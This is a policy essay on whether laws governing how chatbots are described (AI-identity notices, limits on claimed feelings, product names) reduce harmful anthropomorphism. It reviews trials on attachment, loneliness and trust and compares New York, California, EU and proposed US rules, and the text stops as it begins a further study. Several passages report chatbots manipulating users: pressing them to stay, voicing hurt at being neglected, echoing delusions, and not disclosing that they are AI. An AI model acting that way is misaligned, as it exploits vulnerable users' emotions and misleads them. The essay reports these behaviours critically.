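# Can legal rules on how AI is described reduce harmful anthropomorphism?

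## What anthropomorphism is and how a rule about words could affect it

Anthropomorphism means treating or thinking of something nonhuman as if it had human traits. People do it with pets, storms and cars, and also with chatbots, which are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text, and their replies read much like a person's. Some users rely on a chatbot's advice more than its accuracy justifies, some grow attached to it, and some conclude that it has feelings.

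Governments have begun to respond with laws about words. The European Union requires providers to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. New York and California have narrower rules for companion chatbots, which people use to keep up a personal relationship over many conversations (see the 2026 review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). Other laws restrict claims about a chatbot's nature in its output, or the names and professional titles a company may give it. All of these laws are based on the assumption that words shape how people see a machine, and that this affects whether the machine harms them.

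### Four things under one word

Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 works on the ethics of human-like chatbots in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*. They found, roughly, that researchers mostly agree on how to define anthropomorphism but study different things under that definition. When judging a law, it helps to separate four things.

One form of anthropomorphism is mistaken identity, as when a customer messages a support desk and believes an employee is replying. Another is mind attribution, the belief that a system has feelings, intentions, understanding or consciousness. Someone can hold this belief while knowing that the system is software. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's language model LaMDA, knew it was a machine but became convinced that it was sentient. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* uses his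 case to open a discussion of why this impression comes so easily.

Role attribution means crediting a system with a human role or skill, such as a therapist's or a driver's. It doesn't require believing that the system has an inner life, so a user may think a chatbot feels nothing and still treat its advice as a clinician's. Finally, social response means being polite to a program, feeling embarrassed in front of it or missing it, while knowing it is software and attributing no mind to it.

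Mistaken identity, mind attribution and role attribution are beliefs, so a true statement can in principle correct them when they are false. A social response contains no false belief to correct, so it is much less clear how a required statement would affect it.

### ELIZA and the research that followed

The best-known early case of anthropomorphism toward a computer program is ELIZA, a conversation program described by Weizenbaum (1966), a computer scientist at MIT. ELIZA scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, then used a template attached to that keyword to split the sentence and reassemble the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", a template could pick out "you" and "me", keep the words between them and produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program had no representation of what hatred is. Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask a patient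 to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of boats. Users still credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability.

Some of the people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human, which is mistaken identity. The more famous story is about Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote in 1967, yet after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). She was typing something personal in front of another person, so her request hardly needs a delusion to explain it, though Weizenbaum later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

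Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford studied this knowing kind of response in the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers without thinking. They did not call this anthropomorphism, because they used that word only for a sincere belief that the machine has human characteristics. The broader definition includes both this belief and the social responses, because it covers how people treat a machine as well as how they think of it.

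One of the group's founding experiments, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students some facts, quizzed them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either at the same computer or at an identical one in another room. The ten who answered at the same computer gave a mean score of 5.6, against 4.5 for the ten who answered at the other, as if they were being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found a mean of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new technology and stop as it grows familiar. Participants today may also assume that two computers share data, and so may have been polite at both. There is better evidence that people respond socially to chatbots. Ferrario and colleagues cite a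 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in text-based systems have a small positive effect on users' social responses, whose size depends on the kind of cue and the task.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the standard account of when people anthropomorphise. In its theory, people do so more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they want to explain and predict its behaviour, and when they want social contact. The theory was not written with law in mind, but it gives some idea of which factors a rule about words might affect. Removing a human name or a phrase like "I feel" could make human comparisons come less readily to mind. A plain explanation of how the system works might satisfy the wish to understand it, but this is uncertain. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which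 students felt closer to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa after a week of programming workshops, and did not see it as significantly less human-like. Changing the words on a screen would not make people less lonely, so it would not reduce their wish for social contact.

### Three hard cases

Some users know that a companion chatbot is software and still grieve when the company alters it. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion altogether than posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Replika users who were asked to imagine losing their companion expected to mourn it more than any other technology or brand, and to mourn only a pet more.

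Grief over losing an AI companion probably sometimes involves attributing a mind to it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online communities of companion users, found that strong anthropomorphism and intense grief occur together, but this kind of analysis cannot establish which causes the other. Grief itself requires only a social response, and people mourn even houses, which they don't believe have minds. A notice that the companion is an AI would tell a grieving user nothing new, although other words might help. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which users who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than users whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the most attached users benefited most.

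A driver who looks away from the road because the car has a feature with a name like "autopilot" is showing overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its abilities justify. The driver does not think the car is a person or has feelings. If the driver reasons that the feature will notice what an attentive human driver would notice, that is role attribution. If the driver simply overrates the equipment, as one might overrate brakes, it is arguably not anthropomorphism at all. A law against misleading names could prevent a crash in either case, so rules on names may reduce harm without reducing anthropomorphism. Evidence that these rules reduce harm should therefore not count as evidence about how people see minds in machines.

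The last case is someone who says that a program "thinks" as shorthand. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by describing its circuits. Saying this doesn't commit the speaker to any claim about what the program is. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says "it is conscious" could have. They include playing along for enjoyment, giving the answer a survey seems to expect, adopting the idea as a cautious working assumption, ordinary belief and, at the far end, delusion.

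Reinecke cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Figures like this deserve less confidence because the studies record what participants say they think and don't show how many would act on that belief. Self-reports can also understate anthropomorphism. Peters points out that a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

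Shorthand can also mislead people other than the speaker. Peters notes that Replika's owners market the app as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", while a help page states that it is not a sentient being. A customer can believe the advertisement even if nobody at the company does. A sensible rule would therefore consider what an audience is likely to conclude, not the speaker's state of mind.

### Wording rules and design rules

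A wording rule requires or forbids particular words or claims about a product. A design rule governs how a product behaves or how its maker builds it, whatever the product is called. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act contains both. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort users' behaviour, and Article 50 requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI.

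For most products, wording rules are easy to tell apart from design rules, because the label is not part of the contents. The distinction is less clear for chatbots because their output consists of words. The sentence "I missed you" is both a claim about the system and part of its behaviour. A ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings is still a wording rule because it targets the claim, even though a company may have to retrain its model to comply. A ban on pressing users to stay when they try to leave, which Freire and colleagues report that some companion apps do, is a design rule because it applies whatever the messages claim.

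*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for harmful social behaviour in chatbots, names three ways people may enter relationships with AI: they wrongly believe the system is sentient, the system builds intimacy through tactics such as flattery and self-disclosure, or it encourages them to use it more than their purposes require. A wording rule can address the false belief directly, and it can catch some of the intimacy tactics when they take the form of claims such as "I love you". It can do almost nothing about flattery or features that lengthen use, which depend on how the system is designed.

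Wording rules for AI come in three main kinds. Notices to users include identity notices, which state that the user is dealing with an AI and not a person; reminders, which repeat that notice during use; and intent disclosures, which state what the operator has instructed the system to achieve with the user. Limits on self-description restrict what a system's output says or implies about its own nature, feelings or role. Limits on names and titles restrict what companies call their products, including descriptors, which are words such as "light" or "autopilot" that imply a quality.

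| | Notices that it is an AI | Limits on self-description | Limits on names and titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | Directly | Yes, if they ban posing as a person | Little |
| Mind attribution | Weakly, since many who hold the belief know it is software | Directly | Little, except for names that imply feeling |
| Role attribution | Little | Yes, if they ban claims to be a therapist, for example | Directly |
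| Social response | Little, unless a reminder interrupts use | Partly, by removing some cues | Little |

The table shows what each kind of rule could plausibly affect, not what it actually achieves. Intent disclosures do not fit in it because they address influence rather than whether a system is like a human.

### From a rule to a harm

A wording rule can reduce harm only if it changes the words users encounter, those words change what users believe, the new beliefs change what users do, and the new behavior reduces harm. The effect gets smaller at each step.

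An example with invented numbers shows how fast this happens. Suppose one million people use companion chatbots, and 200,000 of them believe the chatbot has feelings for them. Each year 10,000 users suffer serious harm, for example by giving up a medical treatment with the chatbot's encouragement. The believers have a 4% risk and account for 8,000 of these cases, while the other 800,000 users have a 0.25% risk and account for 2,000. The legislature then bans chatbots from claiming feelings and requires a notice that they have none.

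| Link | Invented assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to words | 80% of believers use a service that complies | 160,000 believers meet the new words |
| Words to belief | A quarter of them stop believing | 40,000 people |
| Belief to behaviour | 30% of those change how they use the chatbot | 12,000 people |
| Behaviour to harm | The change halves their 4% risk | 240 cases prevented |

The rule prevents 240 of 10,000 cases, or 2.4%, even though believers suffer four-fifths of the harm and no single assumption is especially pessimistic. Because the fractions multiply, doubling any one of them raises the total only to 480. The hypothetical law may still be worth having, since putting a sentence on a screen costs little and preventing 240 cases matters. But a survey showing that the notice changed a quarter of believers' minds would make the law look much more effective than it is.

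The arithmetic also assumes that the people whose beliefs change are as much at risk as the rest. They may instead be lightly attached users who were never likely to give up treatment, in which case 240 is too high. A rule could also change behavior without changing beliefs. New York's law requires a reminder every three hours of continuous use, and a reminder might prompt someone to stop and go to bed, much as a clock might. If reminders work that way, their wording hardly matters, and the requirement is close to a design rule.

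In practice, the chain can fail at any link. Companies may not comply, or may replace a banned word with another word, colour or design that carries the same message. One of the most common faults in the EUDAIMONIA tests was failing to disclose that the system is an AI when users seemed to take it for a real person. This was also the fault that had improved least in recent models.

An AI label changes no beliefs when users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Almost everyone who received a prominent AI label remembered it afterwards, but the label made no meaningful difference to how far the chatbot moved their opinions. This is probably because 98–99% of participants, including those who saw no label, already knew they were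 talking to an AI. People answering an online survey may be unusually alert to this, and a voice on the telephone might fool more of them. But people who open a text chatbot on purpose may mistake it for a human too rarely for a notice to have much effect.

The later links are harder to observe. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video about sleep with an AI-generated presenter. Every version carried a label saying the presenter was AI-generated, but the more human-like version still gave viewers a stronger sense that someone was present. The researchers measured whether viewers intended to use the advice, not whether they did. Freire and colleagues find the same limitation widely. Few studies vary human-like framing directly, and many of the rest are short tasks or one-off surveys. Experiments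 can therefore estimate the fractions in the upper half of the invented table fairly well, but those in the lower half are still mostly guesses.

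## Whether seeing AI as human-like harms users

Wording rules are a useful remedy for anthropomorphism only if anthropomorphism harms users. Critics of human-like chatbots say anthropomorphism makes users emotionally dependent and lonelier, leads them to trust the system too much and give away private information, and feeds delusions. The evidence for these five harms is uneven, and much of it shows only correlation.

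Researchers can't randomly assign people to see a chatbot as having a mind, but they can randomise how human-like its manner is, how a text describes it, or whether people use one at all. If the groups then differ, the randomised factor is probably the cause. Comparing users who anthropomorphise a lot with users who do so a little gives much weaker evidence, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as how much they want company.

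### Making the same chatbot more human-like

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots. The first experiment involved 1,100 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. They chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, mostly about everyday things like food. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions kept it from claiming to be human or to have a body or emotions. Even so, 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious.

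The 75% looks less alarming given people's own explanations of why the chatbot had or hadn't seemed human. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, a quarter how well it understood their point of view, and over a fifth how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, a soul or morality. An AI model sorted these answers and agreed only moderately with human coders, so the percentages are rough, but sorting errors are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers suggest that asking people whether a chatbot is conscious may itself prompt them to agree.

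The second experiment randomised the chatbot's manner for 2,400 participants, 400 in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil). Half got a chatbot with a human name, a human emoji, informal language and replies of uneven length and speed. The other half got a robot emoji and quick, uniform, neutral replies. Separately, the researchers made the chatbot either warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions, or factual and focused on the task, which produced four versions. Everyone again knew they were talking to an AI.

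The version that was human-like in both respects scored 0.39 points higher than the version that was machine-like in both, on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like. Each change alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of the chatbot's consciousness, intelligence and competence did not change significantly, but ratings on the other items rose, including those for having feelings and a soul. A human-like manner may therefore affect some beliefs about a machine's inner life.

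To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, and a statistical test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. Trust reported in the survey did not rise overall either.

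This is good evidence against a general rise in trust, but it doesn't quite test overtrust. Participants knew the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so the game measured whether they expected it to share them, not whether they would follow its advice about medication. The researchers caution that medical, financial or crisis conversations might go differently.

Users of the most human-like version did engage more, sending a quarter of a standard deviation more messages than users of the least human-like one. They may partly have been reciprocating, because the human-like chatbot also wrote longer replies, though its instructions had not asked for them.

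The results also differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust, engagement and the sense that the chatbot could be a friend. In Japan, a human-like presentation without the added warmth lowered trust and made people less willing to use the chatbot again. The researchers conclude that rules should fit the culture and context, and they oppose blanket restrictions. But about 100 people per version in each country is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. The researchers also estimated six outcomes for three versions in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five would look statistically significant by chance alone.

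### Emotional dependence

Testing whether people become dependent takes longer than a four-minute chat. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot more or less relationship-seeking by steering it, which means directly adjusting the model's internal representations. At the warm end, it joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences and confided in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and distant.

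Users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and better understood, by 10 points. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more, by 2.7 points, for example by wanting to discuss their problems with it between sessions. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as the novelty wore off. They were growing more attached to something they enjoyed less, a pattern also found in research on addiction. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

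This trial is the best evidence that a human-like manner causes attachment, although six points of extra sadness is far short of a disorder. Four weeks of use also shifted people's beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious. The British chatbot could claim lived experience, which the chatbot in the ten-country experiment could not, so its claims about itself may have affected the results. The trial cannot separate the effect of those claims from that of the jokes and the warmth, because it varied all three together.

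The researchers also randomised the topic of conversation, which affected reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed British politics.

A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found much less. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomised whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an emotionally expressive one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. In the first version of the paper, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But that analysis adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, which the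 voices had increased, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can produce differences that aren't real. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use.

Heavier use did go with worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so loneliness could have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse. Likewise, people who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it more as a friend, were more dependent on it, but the dependence could have come first. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT itself helped or hurt. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, and after the first week their mean dependence was 1.45 on a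 scale from 1 to 5, so there was little dependence to study.

### Loneliness and the case for benefits

Chatbots can make lonely people feel better, at least briefly. In the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), the effect depended on the chatbot's manner, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* An unhelpful chatbot did not reduce loneliness, and a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly. A single 15-minute conversation with a helpful, friendly and empathetic chatbot reduced it about as much as talking to a person. Daily conversations over a week also reduced loneliness. The warm manner that critics blame for harm therefore also produced the most benefit.

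Longer trials are less encouraging. In the experiment described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But only those who had texted another student were less lonely on a standard questionnaire at the end. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks a chatbot may fail to help because it gives people no chance to care for someone else. These results don't contradict the earlier experiments, which mostly measured loneliness soon after a conversation.

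Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Replika was evidently not habit-forming for people who had not sought a companion, but this may not hold for those who had.

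The paper's main argument rests on correlations within the Replika group. People who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano think anthropomorphism links wanting company to these social effects, and they call this a possible cause for concern. But they did not randomise anthropomorphism, and the reported effects tended to be good, with people who found Replika more human-like saying it had helped their social lives more. A separate questionnaire on social health showed no such relationship. The correlation between anthropomorphism and reported social effects may partly reflect how people fill in surveys, since some players anthropomorphised the word games and, averaged over the trial, also credited the games with a larger social effect.

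The largest trial found harm from personal conversations with AI. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, there were 12,365 participants, and those assigned to the conversations enjoyed them. They also ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

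Because the assignment was random, the instruction to talk to an AI probably caused these changes. They could be statistically clear but still small, since the researchers designed the trial to detect differences as small as 0.06 standard deviations. The mechanism is also uncertain. In their pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues considered two ways the conversations might do harm: people might dwell on their problems, or the AI might take time that would otherwise go to friends and family. Eating more dinners alone fits the second explanation, but dwelling on problems could also keep people at home. The control group had no substitute task, so a daily diary about one's worries might have had the same effect.

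The trial provides little evidence about anthropomorphism because the researchers did not vary how human-like the AI was, and their plan includes no question about whether participants thought it had feelings. Participants picked an AI tool themselves, so they can't have mistaken it for a person.

The Replika trial may have missed a harm like the one the French trial found. With 78 and 77 people in its two groups, it could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.45 standard deviations, several times the smallest effect the French trial could detect. Replika and general AI tools may also affect people differently, or personal conversations may do harm that small talk does not.

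Survey evidence is weaker. CRÉDOC, a French research institute, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or social conversation feel lonely often or always, compared with 18% of everyone else. But people with more complaints such as insomnia, anxiety or depression were also more likely to use AI this way, so unhappy people may turn to it more. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. However, a researcher told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

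### Trust, private information and delusions

Little evidence suggests that human-like behaviour generally makes people trust chatbots more, and sometimes it makes them trust chatbots less. In *CompanionSim*, a 2026 study, women trusted companion-like chatbots less than other chatbots, while men's ratings did not differ significantly. Trust was lower when chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user and when they described themselves as AI. Frequent AI users gave much higher trust ratings, so trust may come more from finding a system useful than from finding it human. Drivers misled by a name like "autopilot" are a separate case.

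The evidence on privacy mostly concerns how willing people are to disclose things, not whether anyone misused what they disclosed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of users' conversations, found that as the months passed, ChatGPT presented itself as human-like more often and users shared more personal data, and more kinds of it. Both trends could reflect people getting used to the system or bringing it more personal problems. The British trial is better evidence, and the effect it found is small. Warm versions made people 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information, while emotional topics made them 6.7 points more comfortable. Comfort was already high in every group, at 68 out of 100 on average. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people disclosed more when typing than when speaking to a voice, which counts against the idea that people always disclose more to a more human-like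 version.

The evidence on delusions is the weakest, although the possible harm may be the most serious. No ethics board would approve a trial designed to deepen someone's delusion, so the evidence is mostly news reports, lawsuits and studies of how chatbots behave. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that chatbots tend to echo a user's beliefs, even false ones. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite suicides that allegedly resulted in part from intense relationships with AI companions, but they describe most of their own account of how companions cause harm as speculative. It isn't clear how much anthropomorphism contributes. If someone believes that the neighbours are poisoning them and a chatbot agrees, that could do harm whether or not the person thinks the chatbot is conscious.

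### Which harms depend on a false belief

A true statement can correct only a false belief, so for each alleged harm the table lists a false belief that could contribute to it and a way the harm could arise without one. No trial has measured how often each of these occurs.

| Alleged harm | A false belief that could contribute | How it could arise without one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | The companion waits for the user and suffers when left alone | Comfort and habit |
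| Loneliness | The chatbot cares about the user as a friend would | Less time with people, or more time dwelling on problems |
| Overtrust | The system has a professional's judgement | Accepting a fluent answer because checking it takes effort |
| Giving away private information | The chatbot keeps secrets as a friend or doctor would | Needing help with a personal problem |
| Reinforced delusions | The chatbot's agreement is independent confirmation | Repeated encouragement of a belief the user already holds |

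Guilt about leaving an AI companion is the clearest case for correcting users' beliefs. Knox and colleagues report that Replika users have felt guilt and shame at deleting or neglecting their companions, and that some companions have described themselves as hurt by this or afraid of it. One user knew the companion was a program but still worried that it would be left curled up in a corner of its virtual room forever. Replika draws the room, but the program isn't sitting in it between conversations. Saying so plainly might relieve some of the guilt, whereas a notice that only identifies the companion as an AI would not.

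Other users are unhappy because they understand what they are talking to. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of how people come to depend on AI companions, describes a participant who felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI would only repeat the distressing thought. The French participants are probably similar in this respect. If their conversations took time away from friends or made them brood, a rule about how often or how long a chatbot encourages people to talk would address the harm more directly than a rule about what it calls itself.

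Preventing overtrust, privacy harms and delusions mostly requires correcting users' beliefs about the chatbot's role, not its consciousness. Telling users that a chatbot has no feelings doesn't tell them that it may be wrong about a drug interaction or that the company keeps their messages. A law meant to prevent these harms would have to require separate statements of those facts. Even then, someone with a firm delusion may not believe them.

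The way an AI companion is described seems to affect how people see it, at least slightly. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at places such as fairs and a museum to spend 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. Beforehand, each person was randomly assigned to read one of two descriptions. One attributed Jackie's warmth to "deep mind and emotion", and the other said there was no mind or emotion behind it. People who read the first description were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in tune with Jackie. The description made no such difference to whether they thought the exchange could be meaningful or make them better people. Most participants were sceptical anyway, and before meeting Jackie they rated AI's capacity to feel at 2.3 out of 7 on average.

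The experiment measured whether Jackie seemed like a possible companion, not whether anyone came to harm, and its participants had no existing relationship with Jackie. If a description that didn't attribute a mind to a chatbot made it less appealing to someone already attached to it, they might use it less. They might also lose some of the comfort it gives them, since the friendliest chatbot helped most in the loneliness experiments.

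## Rules that make a chatbot say it is not human

The simplest disclosure a law can require of a company is that its chatbot isn't a person. Twelve US states and the European Union now have laws of this kind, and the US Senate is considering another. The laws differ in which systems they cover, how often the notice must appear and what it must contain.

| Law | Systems covered | When a notice is due | What it must convey |
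|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | AI companions, narrowly defined | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Adults: only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Known minors: always, and at least every three hours | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human. Minors also get a reminder to take a break |
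| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Any AI system meant to interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious | The user is interacting with an AI system |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | Chatbots that can talk about a wide range of topics | At the start of each conversation, then about every 30 minutes | The chatbot is an AI and not a human, and is not a licensed professional |

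### What the laws require

New York's legislature passed its law in May 2025, and it took effect that November. The notice requirement is one sentence long, and the New York State Senate publishes it as *Notifications* (2025). A company may speak or write the notice and choose its own words, as long as the notice is clear and conspicuous.

The definition of an AI companion limits the law's reach. According to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The statute joins these conditions with "and", so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings may fall outside the law, even if its users become attached to it. The law also exempts customer-service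 bots and systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT could try to claim that exemption, although some people use it for company.

An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), would have required a notice with set wording, spoken or in bold capitals, telling users that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law leaves out this wording, which addressed the belief that a companion has a mind. Its notice addresses only the belief that the companion is human.

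California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, treats adults and minors differently. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator must give an adult notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the statute does not explain how to apply this test. An app that advertises itself as an AI companion might well not have to notify its adult users. An earlier draft considered by a State Assembly committee would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours. The final version keeps the three-hour reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors.

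In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson, lawyers at DLA Piper, compare the state laws. All twelve require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, though California's requirement for adults is conditional. Some require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated or persistent notices. Washington also bars chatbots from expressly claiming to be human. Most of the laws cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026), McQue reports that technology companies are trying to get wording into state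 laws that would exempt some of their key products.

The EU's rule is much broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied to customer-service bots, voice assistants, companions and social-media bots. It makes an exception where the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly, allowing it only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but a helpdesk chatbot does not.

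Under the guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning that it uses LLMs (large language models). One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually do, partly because people stop noticing banners they see constantly. But the Commission thinks periodic reminders are probably necessary in riskier settings, which include AI companions, health and financial advice, and systems that interact with children. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about whether it is one. This duty may be more useful than a timed reminder, because it applies when there is some sign that the user is mistaken.

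The GUARD Act, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would require the most frequent notices. The original text (US Senate, *GUARD Act*, 2025) would have required a notice at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026 and sent an amended version to the full Senate in May. Chatbots would still have to disclose that they are not human, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. A summary by PolicyRisk gives the interval as about 30 minutes. The bill would also ban AI companions for minors. It is not yet law. In November, senators still hoped to pass online-safety measures through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*), which is one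 way a proposal like this could pass.

Because the required intervals differ, someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes would see six notices under the GUARD Act, including the one at the start. In New York they would see one, or none if they had already seen that day's opening notice.

### Information or interruption

Lawmakers have given two different reasons for these notices. For the European Commission, a notice tells people they are dealing with an AI so that they can decide how far to trust it and avoid relying on it too much. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defended his state's law in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He grants that users know they are talking to an AI, but worries that they gradually start treating it like a person anyway. He thinks a reminder interrupts that process.

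A notice that a chatbot is not human might work by informing users, in which case one should be enough, or by interrupting them, in which case its timing matters more than its wording. There is now good evidence on notices as information, at least for political persuasion, but almost none on notices as interruptions.

### A test of the notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each of the 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated the policy again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign.

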